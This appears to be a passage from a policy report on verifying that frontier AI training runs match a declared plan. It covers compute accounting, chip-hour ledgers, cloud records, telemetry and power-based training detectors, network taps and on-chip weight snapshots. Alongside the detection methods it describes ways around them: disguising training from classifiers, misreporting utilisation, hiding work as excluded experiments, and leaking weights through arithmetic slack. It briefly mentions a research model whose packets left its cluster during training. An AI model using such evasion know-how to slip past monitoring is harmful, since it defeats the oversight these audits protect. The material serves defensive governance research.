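| RL attempts | No separate rule, but count all compute that adds to the model's capabilities | Count them, because they depend on the model's current state |
| Discarded experiments | Leave them out if they helped only through what people learned | Leave them out |
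| Distillation | Leave out the teacher's training | Leave out the teacher's training, but count running it to label the student's data |
| Merged models | Count the training behind all the merged weights | Count a shared base once, plus each model's separate training |

The choice of rule can change the total tenfold. Suppose a developer builds a mixture-of-experts model from ten existing models, each trained with 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission's rule on existing weights would give 10²⁶ FLOP. Erben and colleagues would by default count only the largest of the ten, which gives 10²⁵, though they concede that a developer could hide compute this way.

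The Commission's rules for counting compute toward a legal threshold may not suit an audit. They exclude failed experiments, because these improve a model only through the lessons people draw from them, and public synthetic data, because it may be indistinguishable from other public data. But a developer could use either exclusion to hide undeclared training. It could report extra pretraining as a failed experiment, or train a teacher model that the reviewer never approved and distil it into the declared model.

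The excluded work can be large. *A full accounting of models GPU use* reports that experiments and synthetic data had the greatest environmental impact of any part of developing the third generation of Olmo, the Allen Institute for AI's open models. Development as a whole used about 12.3 gigawatt-hours of electricity. These findings concern environmental impact and energy, not FLOP, but they suggest that counting only the final training run could omit most of the computing.

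Erben and colleagues would also let developers skip detailed tracking of operations that together make up less than 20% of total compute, unless the regulator asks for it. RL accounts for 10% in the example plan, so the developer could leave the whole stage out of its detailed tracking, including the cyber-attack environments in deviation C.

A plan can solve most of this by listing every category of work and stating which ones count towards its ceilings. The developer then reports compute for all of them, even those that don't count. This matters especially for the hardware estimate, because chip-hours include everything the chips did. The auditor has to subtract the other work before comparing that estimate with the model-based figure.

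### Reinforcement learning

The six-operations formula assumes that the model learns once from every token it processes. In RL, it first has to generate its attempts, and it may never learn from many of them. A developer might, for example, discard a task on which every attempt failed. Generating a token requires only a forward pass, or about two operations per parameter, while learning from it takes six. If the model generates *g* tokens for each one it learns from, the stage costs

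C ≈ (2g + 6) × N × D

where *D* now counts only the tokens the model learns from. Generation costs more than learning once *g* exceeds three.

In the example plan, RL has a cap of 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the model generates five tokens for each one it learns from, the cap allows it to learn from 625 billion tokens, using 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and to generate about 3.1 trillion, using 2.5 × 10²⁴. An auditor who counted only the compute for weight updates would find less than 40% of the RL compute.

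If the grader is itself a model, it adds two operations per parameter for each token it processes. Some methods also limit how far training moves the model from its starting point by running a frozen copy of it, which adds another two operations per parameter per token. The token counts should include prompts and tool outputs, because the model has to process those too.

Generation can take far more compute than weight updates when the model searches through many possibilities before each action. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Erben and colleagues calculate that it used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to choose each move and 10¹¹ FLOP to update its weights from that move, a ratio of 540 to 1.

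Estimating compute from chip-hours is harder for RL than for pretraining. A language model generates each attempt one token at a time, and for each token the chips have to read the weights from memory to do relatively little arithmetic, so utilisation is lower. If utilisation were 10% for generation and 40% for learning, generation would use a quarter of the operations but 57% of the chip time, even if the model learned from every token it generated. An auditor who applied 40% to all the hours would overstate the compute of the generating chips by a factor of four. It is better to measure the generating and learning chips separately and to count the tokens in the stored attempts, including the discarded ones.

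No reliable standard exists for how much of a frontier run's compute goes to RL. Erben and colleagues say that most developers don't publish compute by stage. They cite an outside estimate from early 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for its reasoning model R1 on post-training. They write that a year earlier they would not have expected so large a share. By contrast, the Allen Institute for AI tuned a 405-billion-parameter model called Tülu on pairs of better and worse answers for about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly a thousandth of 1% of the compute behind the original model. These examples are too old and too different to show what is normal for a frontier model in 2026, so the reviewer has to take the RL ceiling from the developer's own plan and judge whether it is reasonable.

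### How small a deviation the total can reveal

The European Commission accepts an estimate if the developer believes it is accurate to within 30%, partly because some estimates are made before training ends. For a reported total of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the margin is 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is more than the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk and enough to train the example model on another 5 trillion tokens, whereas Deviation A adds only 3 trillion.

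The auditor's chance of noticing deviation A depends on the error in the estimate. Suppose errors follow a bell curve, 95% of them fall within the stated margin, and the auditor investigates any estimate that exceeds the plan's ceiling by more than the margin. An honest run that used its full allowance would trigger an investigation about 2.5% of the time. Deviation A would trigger one about 91% of the time with a 10% margin and about 25% of the time with a 30% margin.

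Those figures apply only if the auditor has already subtracted any repeated and discarded work. The example plan allows 10% extra in pretraining for such work, so the chips in an honest run could perform up to 4.36 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Deviation A would bring the total to 4.72 × 10²⁵, only 8% higher, which a 10% error could easily hide.

The Llama 3.1 405B run is some evidence that a 10% margin is achievable for pretraining a dense model if the records are good. The parameter count is known exactly, the training software can count tokens, and the logs can record sequence lengths and chip-hours. Ordinary disclosures probably won't allow the same precision, given the average difference among the 23 models. A 10% margin would be harder still to achieve for a run with a lot of RL, where utilisation varies more.

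A developer could hide deviation A by reporting the true chip-hours and lying about utilisation. Training on 18 trillion tokens at 40% utilisation takes about as long as training on 15 trillion at 33%, and both rates are ordinary. Erben and colleagues suggest adding a third estimate based on energy use, but they concede that comparing figures that all come from the developer would not detect fraud. For example, the developer could choose a false token count and a false utilisation that agree with each other.

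The auditor can test the claimed utilisation by running the declared code for a few hundred steps on the same kind of cluster. The example's 16,384 chips would process a batch of 16 million tokens in about 5.9 seconds at 40% utilisation and about 7.1 seconds at 33%. If the test runs at the faster speed, the developer has to explain why the full run took so long. The developer could slow down the code before handing it over, so the auditor should use the version whose digest the developer filed before training.

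No realistic improvement to the estimate of total compute would reveal deviation C. Its 2 × 10²³ FLOP is 0.5% of the run, equivalent to a change in utilisation from 40% to 40.2%. Developers often round utilisation to the nearest whole percentage point, which alone can shift the estimate by more than twice as much. If the undeclared environments merely replaced approved ones, they added no compute, and deviations B and E add almost none. In deviation D, the developer used the compute before the declared run began, so looking for it means finding out what the chips were doing then.

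## Cluster logs, bills and the accounting of every chip-hour

To find deviation D, the auditor has to know what the developer's chips were doing in the months before the declared run. Records of this already exist because engineers need them to schedule work and trace faults, and accountants need them to pay bills. Except in the row on cloud invoices, the table describes the usual arrangement when the developer owns the cluster.

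| Record | Who holds it | What it shows | How easily the developer could alter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job scheduler entries | Developer | Which job had which chips, when, and who submitted it | Easily: an administrator can edit the database, and the submitter picks the job's name |
| Chip telemetry | Developer | Each chip's power draw, memory use and activity, often every second | Easy to delete, harder to fake convincingly |
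| Checkpoint writes | Developer | Time and size of each saved copy of the weights | File times are easy to reset; the storage system's own log takes more work |
| Storage reads | Developer | Which files a job loaded | An administrator can edit the log or switch it off |
| Code commits | Developer, often with a copy at a hosting company | Who changed which line of code | Authors can rewrite the history and its dates, but older copies expose this |
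| Access logs | Developer's security team | Who logged in or opened a file | Hard for one engineer, easy for the company |
| Cloud invoices | Cloud provider and developer | Type and number of chips rented, and for how long | The developer can't change the provider's copy |
| Electricity bills | Utility and site owner | Energy used by the whole site, typically per month | The developer can't change the utility's copy |

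Storage reads are the most direct evidence of deviation D, which has to load about 800 gigabytes of existing weights (at two bytes per parameter) before its first step, whereas a run that starts from random weights has no checkpoint to load. The undeclared text in deviation B would fill about 300 gigabytes at four bytes per token. If it were in a separate file, that file would appear in the read log. If the developer had mixed it into a declared file, that file's digest would no longer match the manifest. For deviation E, the commit history should show when the grader's code began to receive the model's reasoning, unless the mistake was in an untracked settings file.

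Checkpoint times can reveal deviation A. At about 5.9 seconds per batch, checkpoints 1,000 steps apart should appear every 98 minutes. If the developer put 20% more text into each batch, the checkpoints would appear every 118 minutes. The developer could reset the file times, but would also have to change the storage log, the scheduler entries and the telemetry to match.

### The chip-hour ledger

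The auditor can combine these records in a ledger, a method researchers call compute accounting. First, the auditor lists every chip the developer owns or rents, with the dates it entered and left service. The auditor then assigns each chip's hours to declared jobs, such as pretraining, experiments or serving users, or to repairs and idle time, and investigates any hours left over. In Scher and Thiergart (2024), *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, the operator has to show that the unverified chip-hours are too few for a violation.

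The list of chips comes from purchase records, rental contracts and, if the government keeps one, a chip registry. Inspectors can compare it with the serial numbers on a random sample of chips, but a serial number doesn't prove that a chip works. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme used non-working replica servers with serial-number stickers to fool inspectors, according to Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors make sure the equipment runs and check the labels for tampering.

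At 40% utilisation, an H100 performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so the example's 64 days of pretraining take 25.3 million chip-hours. The next table compares that total with the chip-hours other work would use at the same utilisation.

| Undeclared work | Chip-hours | Share of 25.3 million |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation A, 3 trillion extra tokens | 5.1 million | 20% |
| Deviation D, per trillion tokens of earlier training | 1.7 million | 6.7% |
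| Deviation C, the cyber-attack environments | 140,000 | 0.6% |
| Training a separate 8-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens | 34,000 | 0.13% |
| Fine-tuning the example model on 1 billion tokens | 1,700 | 0.007% |

An unexplained 1% of chip-hours, or about 250,000, is far too little for a second large pretraining run (deviation A) but more than enough for a short round of fine-tuning (deviation C), which could take the whole cluster only six minutes. Faults and restarts could easily leave a gap of that size in an honest developer's records, so the ledger is good evidence against deviation A but almost no evidence against deviation C.

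These shares also shrink as the developer's fleet grows. In a fleet ten times as large, deviation A takes only 2% of the chip-hours over the same 64 days. The ledger has to cover every chip in the fleet, because the developer could do the extra training on any cluster big enough. It also has to begin well before the declared run, because a ledger that opened on the first day of pretraining would miss all the training behind deviation D's starting weights.

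Assigning an hour to a declared job doesn't show that the job needed it. Baker and colleagues suggest dividing the declared operations by the number a chip could perform in an hour at the highest utilisation the developer could plausibly have reached. This stops a developer from hiding extra work by claiming that its code was slow, but it can also raise false alarms. If the auditor assumes 50% and the chips really achieved 40%, the declared pretraining accounts for only 20.2 million chip-hours, leaving 5.1 million, the same number deviation A would need. If the auditor instead accepts 40% when the chips ran at 43%, the developer has 1.8 million spare chip-hours, enough to train on another 1.1 trillion tokens. A timed test of the declared code would narrow the range of plausible utilisation.

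Counting operations instead of hours still lets a developer try to pass off undeclared training as repeated work. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, repeated work raises a declared run of 10²⁵ FLOP to 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The auditor can avoid these estimates for some chips. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing chips into pods of, for example, 128, with only slow connections between pods. Such pods can serve users but can't efficiently join a large training run, so the auditor can rule out large-scale pretraining on them without knowing how heavily they were used. Scher and Thiergart warn that advances in distributed training, which splits a run across separate groups of chips, could undermine this. The pods could also still run small training jobs. At 40% utilisation, one pod could fine-tune the example model on a billion tokens in about 13 hours.

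### Tamper-evident logging

Because the developer writes most of the ledger's entries, the auditor needs to know whether anyone changed them later. The developer can chain the cluster's logs with digests, as it does the plan's amendment log. But a developer that holds the only copy can change an entry and recompute every later digest.

To prevent this, the developer has to regularly send the latest digest to the auditor or to a timestamping service, which adds the time to the digest and signs both. A developer that sends one digest a day still has up to a day to rewrite the newest entries.

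A broken chain reveals a change but doesn't restore the original entry. Write-once storage preserves the original because it prevents anyone, even an administrator, from overwriting or deleting a file before a set date. It works best when another company runs it, since the owner of the discs can still destroy them.

A developer could also leave events out of the log. If every chip has to report once a minute, even when idle, missing reports are easy to spot. The example cluster would produce about 1.5 billion reports in 64 days, but a single Merkle root could cover them all.

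None of these measures can show that an entry was true when the developer made it. If an engineer labels a fine-tuning job as customer service, or the logging software reports a busy chip as idle, the chain preserves the false entry. The main benefit is that a developer can't wait until the audit to decide what to hide. This seriously hinders a company that discovers an embarrassing mistake partway through a run, but is less of an obstacle to a covert adversary that planned the deviation from the start.

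### Cloud providers as witnesses

Records are harder to falsify when another company keeps them. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, 2024) used cloud providers' privacy policies and interviews to examine what data providers already collect. Providers know how many chips of each type a customer rents and for how long, and the study rates these billing records as very difficult or impossible for customers to alter. Providers also monitor power use and network traffic. A customer could change its workload to make those measurements misleading, but doing so would probably reduce performance.

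The provider also has a commercial reason to record every chip-hour, because it charges for them. To understate its use, the developer would need the provider to falsify its invoices and either forgo the payment or disguise it. A developer that owns its cluster controls the inventory, the scheduler and the telemetry, and there is no invoice to check them against. The electricity bill is still independent, but it is a coarse check. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that power use alone can't distinguish AI training from work such as climate simulation, and that no published study gives a false-positive rate for detecting training this way.

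Avellar and Grunewald propose a regular audit based on the provider's records to enforce export controls. The provider would calculate each customer's compute, add up its jobs, check the sum against the total hours billed, and report twice a year. They classify the mechanism as new and rate its effectiveness as medium. A domestic auditor could compare the same report with the developer's scheduler entries.

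An invoice is most useful when the rental period matches the run. If the developer rents 16,384 chips only for pretraining, deviation A adds 13 days to the bill. If it reserves them for a year, the bill covers 144 million chip-hours with or without the deviation. In that case the auditor also needs the provider's measurements of what the chips were doing. Those measurements can't show the data or the code, which providers normally don't inspect.

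Some providers aren't independent enough to be good witnesses. Google trains its own models in its own data centres, and Microsoft, Amazon and Google have all invested in AI developers that rent their chips. Each provider also sees only the use of its own machines. Avellar and Grunewald therefore suggest that providers share information about large customers, as banks do to detect fraud. Without such a system, the auditor has to check the developer's payments for other rentals and ask its staff about them, with penalties for false answers.

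### Recognising training from telemetry

Telemetry can test whether the ledger's labels are true. Training and inference (running a finished model) use a chip differently, partly because only training includes a backward pass. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that reached 95% accuracy on AI workloads, but caution that even a 5% error rate may be too high if each false alarm goes to a regulator. In April 2026, Ansari wrote that nobody had systematically tested such classifiers on deliberately disguised workloads.

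Two months later, Rahman and Tajdari reported such a test in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026). They recorded nine standard readings from Nvidia chips once a second, including power, temperature, memory use and data traffic. Recording these doesn't measurably slow the work or expose the model or its data. They made 1,404 runs on nine chip models, totaling about 117 chip-hours. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and 185 were other work such as graphics and cryptocurrency mining. In 421 of the training runs, they tried to disguise what the chips were doing.

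The classifier, a collection of 400 decision trees, used 30 seconds of readings at a time to determine whether the chip was training a model. It was right 98.2% of the time, recognising 98.9% of training and wrongly flagging 3.06% of everything else as training.

Over five rounds, the researchers also invented disguises and then retrained the classifier to detect them, trying 20 families of disguise in all. To see how well the classifier would detect a new kind, they left out each family in turn, trained it on the rest and tested it on the one left out. Average detection was 92.2%. It was at least 99.6% for every family that spread training over several chips, but only 43% for the hardest family, a light form of fine-tuning disguised by someone who had studied the classifier. The classifier therefore has the same weak spot as the ledger. Some disguises also made the rest of the computer work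 harder, which did not show in the chip's readings but was detected by a power meter at the wall socket.

An auditor could use such a classifier to look for deviation D among hours that the developer had declared as inference or idle. It wouldn't help with deviations A, B or E, which occur within jobs already labelled as training. The RL stage might also be difficult, because Rahman and Tajdari list no separate category for RL runs, and chips that generate attempts for RL are doing inference even though they are part of a training job.

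If a developer's other chips spent 25 million hours serving users, a false-alarm rate of 3.06% would flag about 770,000 of those hours as training, more than five times what deviation C needs. Combining the results over a whole job should remove many of these errors, but not if an unusual workload looks like training throughout. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an inspector read the code of a permitted job once, record its telemetry, and later investigate only when the readings depart from that pattern. This remedy suits a domestic audit. At four bytes each, 64 days of all nine readings from the example cluster would fill about 3.3 terabytes, less than 1% of the space its checkpoints need.

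Rahman and Tajdari tested at most eight chips at a time, all in one machine, so their figures may not hold for a cluster of 16,384. They also assume that nobody tampers with the readings. A cloud provider can collect them through software that its customer doesn't control. But if the developer owns the cluster, its administrators run that software and could replace the readings with false ones before the classifier receives them.

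## Network taps and power measurements taken from outside the chips

Telemetry is weak evidence when the developer's own software reports it. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) point out in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* that if this software replayed old readings from an approved job while the chips did something else, no classifier could detect the fraud. The auditor can avoid this problem by attaching its own sealed instruments to the cables that carry data and electricity to the chips.

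These instruments record nothing from before they are installed, so the reviewer has to require them when it approves the plan. To catch deviation D, both the instruments and the chip-hour ledger would have to start recording even earlier. Gargiulo and Kulp expect a regulator to need physical access to the hardware and probably a continuous presence on site. That is a lot to ask for a single run, but more reasonable at a company that trains one model after another in the same buildings.

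### Fingerprinting a cluster's traffic

A network tap copies the data that passes through a cable. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a device that would hash everything entering or leaving a data centre. It sits between the centre's internal network and the outside world, at a point where the data is usually unencrypted. The data travels in packets, each with a header (addresses and similar details) and a payload (the content). The check has four steps:

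1. The device overwrites any header field that the sender could have chosen freely and sends the packets on at a fixed rate, so that neither the headers nor the timing can carry a hidden message.
2. It hashes the payloads in groups and sends only the digests to the auditor. Both sides note the time.
3. The developer stores the content behind every digest.
4. Later, the auditor picks digests at random. For each one, the developer sends the inputs and outputs to a secure facility, which re-runs the declared job and checks whether it gives the same digest. The auditor learns the result without seeing the data.

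The developer and the auditor don't have to trust the same chip. A passive optical splitter diverts part of the light in a fibre down a second path, so each side can watch what the other's equipment sends. The developer can confirm that only digests reach the auditor, and the auditor can confirm that the developer hasn't altered them. The two sides together generate the random values needed for the overwritten header fields. Each commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two.

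If the declared job can't reproduce a digest, something else produced the traffic. Checking 3,200 records at random would have about a 96% chance of catching a developer that misreported 0.1% of them. Passing the checks is also evidence that the declared jobs ran, which supports the chip-hour ledger.

Hashing packets in larger groups leaves the auditor with fewer digests to store but makes each one slower to check. One digest per packet would mean storing an enormous number of them, while one digest per month would take a month of computing to check. Very small groups could also expose the developer's secrets, because the auditor could hash likely phrases until one matched. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a specialised chip could recover any meaningful sequence of fewer than seven tokens within a month. They recommend putting at least ten tokens in each message or hashing many packets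 together.

### What the device would cost and what it would miss

Cankaya and colleagues estimated storage for a cluster of 100,000 chips answering users' questions. In the worst case, with every token sent in its own packet, the developer would have to keep about 1,260 petabytes a year, on hard drives costing roughly €22.5 million. The auditor would keep another 200 petabytes of digests. They estimate that the drives would cost less than 1% as much as such a data centre, and expect that better data management could cut the storage by several orders of magnitude. A small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months, and the parts would cost less than the engineers' time.

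Pretraining would produce much less traffic. The example run would bring in about 60 terabytes of text, at four bytes per token, and send out at most 750 terabytes of checkpoints. Deviation B's undeclared text would make up 0.5% of the incoming data. If it crossed the tapped link, 598 random checks of incoming traffic would have a 95% chance of finding some of it, provided someone compared the revealed content with the data manifest. Deviation D's 800 gigabytes of starting weights would also be easy to notice in the incoming traffic. The tap would miss either one if it was already inside the data centre when monitoring began.

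A tap could also test whether a model was trained without internet access, as OpenAI now recommends. In the September incident, packets from the research model would have crossed the boundary and left digests that couldn't have come from the declared job. But an auditor who sampled at random might easily have missed a few packets among millions, so the plan would need a rule that flags any unexpected connection.

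Nobody has yet tested the whole design on hardware. A software simulation handled about 39 million bits per second, whereas a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion. Other engineers have built devices that clean packet headers at the higher speed, so the gap may only reflect the simulation's simple code. A more serious concern is that the design assumes data has no other route out of the building. It leaves it to others to guard against hidden radios and signals sent along power lines.

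The device also can't completely stop data from leaving. A check has to tolerate small variations in the hardware's arithmetic, which leaves room for about 0.1 bits of hidden information in each token of a model's answers. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a cluster of 200,000 chips serving users at full capacity could leak about 40 million bits per second this way. At that rate, all of the example model's weights could leak out in less than two days. Making the arithmetic exactly repeatable would shrink the leak. A cluster that only trains sends no answers to users, so it has far less room to hide data.

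### Traffic between machines and inside them

A tap at the cluster's boundary doesn't show what the machines inside are doing. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that their device prevents the results of hidden work from being removed, but doesn't directly prevent the work itself. They suggest adding taps on the cables between machines, which could capture the numbers that chips exchange as they compute, but leave the details to a later paper. In deviation E, the model's reasoning goes to a grader that may run in the same cluster, so it might never reach the boundary tap.

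Even taps between machines would miss the data that chips in the same server exchange over its internal links. This gap matters more for small jobs. The example model's weights fill 800 gigabytes, more than the 640 gigabytes of memory on a server's eight H100s, so training it requires sending data between servers. But Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on only eight H100s. Apart from loading data and saving results, a job of that size could run without sending anything over a tapped cable.

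### Recognising training from a chip's current

The electricity a chip draws changes with the work it does, even if that work stays inside one server. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and recorded its current in five-second stretches, sampling 10 million times a second. Their 930 recordings covered training and inference on 17 open language models, plus 25 other kinds of work. A classifier identified the type of work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. The clearest sign of training was a brief drop in current when the chip adjusted the model's weights. The current drops because that step is limited mainly by memory speed.

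They also made 680 recordings of training disguised as inference in four ways, which slowed the training by 28–69%. They tested the classifier on each disguise after training it only on the other three. It caught at least 99% of the recordings for three of the disguises and 48–88% for the fourth, which rose to at least 98% when they added a rule to detect the drop in current. The method barely lost accuracy when they kept only one in 256 samples, which suggests that a much slower instrument would be enough.

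Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, followed Scher and Thiergart's suggestion to record permitted work and investigate whatever departs from it. A detector built this way needs no examples of prohibited training. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 and divided it into five-second windows. The permitted work was idling and two phases of inference, reading a prompt and writing an answer.

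Kimpson fitted the detector, an isolation forest, only to this permitted work. The detector splits the windows at random by their measured properties and scores each window by how few splits separate it from the rest, since unusual windows separate quickly. Kimpson set the alarm threshold so that 5% of the windows from other recordings of permitted work would exceed it. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the windows of prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways.

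For continuous monitoring, Kimpson required three of five consecutive windows to exceed the threshold before an alarm started. On a separate test day, the monitor detected all 188 hidden episodes of training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. Less than half an hour of the permitted work was inference, so the false-alarm rate on a busy chip is uncertain. If each of the example cluster's 16,384 chips had a probe and gave one false alarm every 8.8 hours, the auditor would receive about 1,900 false alarms an hour.

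The test was also easier than a real audit would be. Kimpson used a model with only 168 million parameters, and none of the disguises adapted to the detector. Much of the detection evidence came from recordings made while the method was still in development.

### When the reference recording is wrong

The detector's accuracy depends on its recordings of permitted work, which the auditor has to make on the developer's own chips. If the recordings leave out a permitted kind of work entirely, the false alarms make the mistake obvious. In one of Kimpson's tests, the recordings left out idling, and the alarm sounded for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle.

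Other mistakes are harder to notice. Kimpson added some training to the recordings that set the threshold. Once that training made up about 5% of the recordings, the threshold rose so far that the detector missed every window of the hidden training that most resembled permitted work. The detector raised no extra alarms on permitted work, so the auditor would have had no reason to suspect a fault. An honest error had a similar effect. When Kimpson fitted the detector to one kind of permitted work but set the threshold with two, the detector missed all 188 episodes.

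The auditor can test the detector by running some training and checking that it is flagged. This would have exposed the honest error, because that detector flagged only 0.17% of ordinary training. It wouldn't have exposed the corrupted threshold, because the detector still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training while missing the harder case. Kimpson therefore recommends testing with training that closely resembles permitted work and having an auditor witness the original recording. The recording should also span several days, because a detector using a reference recorded on one day flagged 29% of the same kind of inference on other days.

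### Why the current doesn't identify the data

Kimpson's alarm means that a chip did something undeclared, which may not have been training. In an audit of an approved run, the detector would have to distinguish the approved training from other training. Kimpson didn't test this, and one result suggests it would be hard. The detector responded to training in the same way whether or not the software kept the weight adjustments. Measurements of the current are unlikely to show what a model learned if they don't show whether it changed at all.

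In deviation B, the chips do practically the same arithmetic on the undeclared text as on the approved text. Changed rewards are no easier to detect, because in RL a different score changes the direction of the weight adjustments but hardly changes the amount of work. Traffic digests tie data to a declared job, but they don't show whether the reviewer approved that data or how a grader scored it. Someone has to open the files and compare them with the plan to find that out.

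### Measuring a whole data centre

An auditor could put one meter on the data centre's electricity supply instead of fitting a probe to every chip. When thousands of chips train together, they compute at high power, then use less power while they exchange results, and repeat this cycle about once a second. The facility's power use rises and falls with the cycle. The cycle's frequency drifts as chips overheat or slow down, so a test for one fixed frequency soon stops detecting it.

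Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, follow the beat with a method borrowed from sonar. Their software divides five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second pieces and measures how strongly each frequency stands out in each piece. It then searches for the path from piece to piece with the highest score:

score = (sum of strengths along the path − sum of frequency jumps) / number of pieces

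Random fluctuations rarely produce a strong path without large jumps, so a high score suggests training. In simulations with a 1% false-alarm rate, the tracker detected at least 96% of unconcealed training. The meter must take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. The tracker still found training that used only a fifth of the data centre's AI power. The most effective concealment method tested escaped detection in 13% of simulated day-long runs, but in a small experiment, training with it needed 93% more compute to produce an equally good model.

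Nobody has confirmed these results in a real data centre. The simulated training follows published measurements, but the researchers devised the simulated inference themselves and haven't checked it against real readings. Batteries installed to smooth the load on the grid could also erase the beat, unless the auditor put a meter between them and the chips. The tracker searched for 0.3 to 1.7 beats a second, but the example run completes a batch every 5.9 seconds, or about 0.17 beats a second. Kimpson and colleagues say an auditor could search lower frequencies by using longer pieces, but they didn't test this.

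If the method worked at that speed, it could help with deviation A, although none of these studies tried to count batches. Extra batches would make the beat go on longer, and larger batches would slow it down. The auditor could compare the beat with the checkpoint times in the developer's storage log.

The meter is much less useful for measuring how much computing the chips did. It measures only total energy use, which combines declared operations, any hidden ones, and overheads such as idle power. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found in tests on Nvidia A100 chips that the energy per operation varied about 25-fold, depending mostly on the number format. Even when the auditor knew the format of the declared work, a chip could hide operations equal to 41% of its full capacity without drawing suspicious amounts of energy. Over the example's 64 days,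 the same share of the cluster's capacity would be about 3.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly as much as all the approved pretraining.

Kimpson and colleagues calculate that an auditor could reduce the undetectable share to 5.9% by re-running the declared work. The auditor would also need further evidence, including the chips' clock speed, which no existing method can reliably provide. They also had to assume that any hidden work resembled one of two kinds they had measured, and they give no figure for a cluster of many chips. If 5.9% held for the example cluster, about 5.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP would be unaccounted for, which is somewhat less than deviation A adds and about 26 times as much as deviation C uses.

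## Logging and attestation on the chip itself

Power readings and network traffic can show that a chip was training a model, but they are poor evidence of which model. The weights in the chip's memory, which change during training, are better evidence. A frontier model is too big for one chip, so each chip holds a piece of it, called a shard, and updates that piece after every batch. Shavit points out that a shard contains millions or billions of weights, so it has far more than 2^1,000,000 possible values even if each weight is rounded to a single bit. Two different runs will therefore practically never produce the same shard by accident.

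Shavit's 2023 proposal uses these shards as fingerprints. It relies on firmware, the low-level software that controls a chip, and has five steps:

1. At random moments, the firmware briefly freezes the chip and copies its shard to storage that the developer controls. If the developer could predict these moments, it could swap in harmless weights just beforehand.
2. The firmware hashes the shard. It either keeps the digest in memory that only the firmware can write to, or signs it and sends it to a server the auditor trusts. In the second case, the chip stays frozen until the server confirms receipt.
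3. The developer reports each digest, along with digests of the training transcript that explains it.
4. An inspector examines a random sample of chips on site or at a neutral location. The inspector checks each chip's serial number, reads its stored digests and looks for signs of tampering.
5. The developer produces the shard behind each digest, and the auditor tests whether the declared transcript would have led to it.

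A shard that fits no declared transcript is evidence of undeclared work. In deviation A, the 13 extra days of training would leave shards that appear nowhere in a transcript of 15 trillion tokens. Deviation D would also leave unmatched shards if the firmware was already running when the developer trained the hidden starting weights.

An honest developer has to keep a transcript for every job on the monitored chips, including small experiments and abandoned branches. Without one, nobody can tell whether a shard came from a small run or a large one. Marin, for instance, would have needed a transcript for the cooldown it abandoned.

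The firmware also has to find the weights, which different programs store in different parts of memory. Shavit suggests that the developer declare the location and that the firmware save a copy of the compiled code, so that the auditor can check the declaration later. Baker and colleagues say that locating the model and data when a developer deliberately obscures its code is an open research problem. Some chips do work that involves no weights, such as climate modelling. Until there is a reliable way to recognise such work, some chips will need exemptions, and the scheme can't rule out training on those chips.

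### How many chips to inspect

Suppose a developer hides a run on 1,000 of the example cluster's 16,384 chips (6.1%). By the sampling formula, an inspector who examines 48 random chips has a 95% chance of picking at least one of the 1,000. Shavit assumes one inspector can check at least 1,000 chips a year, so checking 48 would take one person about two and a half weeks.

The figure of 48 assumes that every chip in the hidden run logged at least one snapshot. If a chip takes *f* snapshots a day on average, its chance of logging at least one in *t* days is

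1 − e^(−f × t).

Shavit's worked examples use one snapshot every ten days, so *f* is 0.1. The table applies that rate to several kinds of hidden work, assuming 40% utilisation.

| Hidden work | Chips and time | Involved chips that log it | Inspections for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation A, 3 trillion extra tokens | 16,384 for 13 days | 72% | 3 |
| A month-long run | 1,000 for 30 days | 95% | 51 |
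| Deviation C, run as a separate job | 1,000 for 6 days | 44% | 110 |
| Fine-tuning the example model on 1 billion tokens | 1,000 for under two hours | 0.7% | About 7,000 |

Snapshots are therefore much more sensitive than the chip-hour ledger, which could not reveal deviation C. But the table gives only the chance of finding a snapshot of the hidden work. If the developer mixed the cyber-attack environments into the approved RL stage, the snapshots would come from the declared run, and the auditor would have to replay that stage to find the difference.

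More frequent snapshots would catch shorter jobs but slow down the training, because chips that train together have to wait for one another and freezing one can hold up the rest. If each chip had a snapshot taken every ten days, the cluster would take about 1,640 a day, or one every 53 seconds. If each snapshot paused the whole cluster for a second, the cluster would lose about 2% of its time. With one snapshot per chip per day, it would lose about 19%.

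Shavit designed the scheme to enforce a limit on compute. A snapshot proves a violation of that limit only if the chip took it after the run had passed the limit, so he guarantees detection only for runs that use at least twice the limit. Auditors checking training against a plan can act on any shard that fits no declared transcript, even one from early in a hidden run.

### What attestation proves

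The auditor also has to know that the chips used the logging firmware. Hardware attestation can provide evidence of this, and accelerators such as Nvidia's H100 already have the main parts. Ansari describes how Nvidia fuses keys into the H100 during manufacture. When the chip starts, a process called secure boot checks the manufacturer's signature on the firmware and prevents unsigned firmware from running. The chip also needs rollback protection, which blocks older signed versions so that the owner can't reinstall one that predates the logging.

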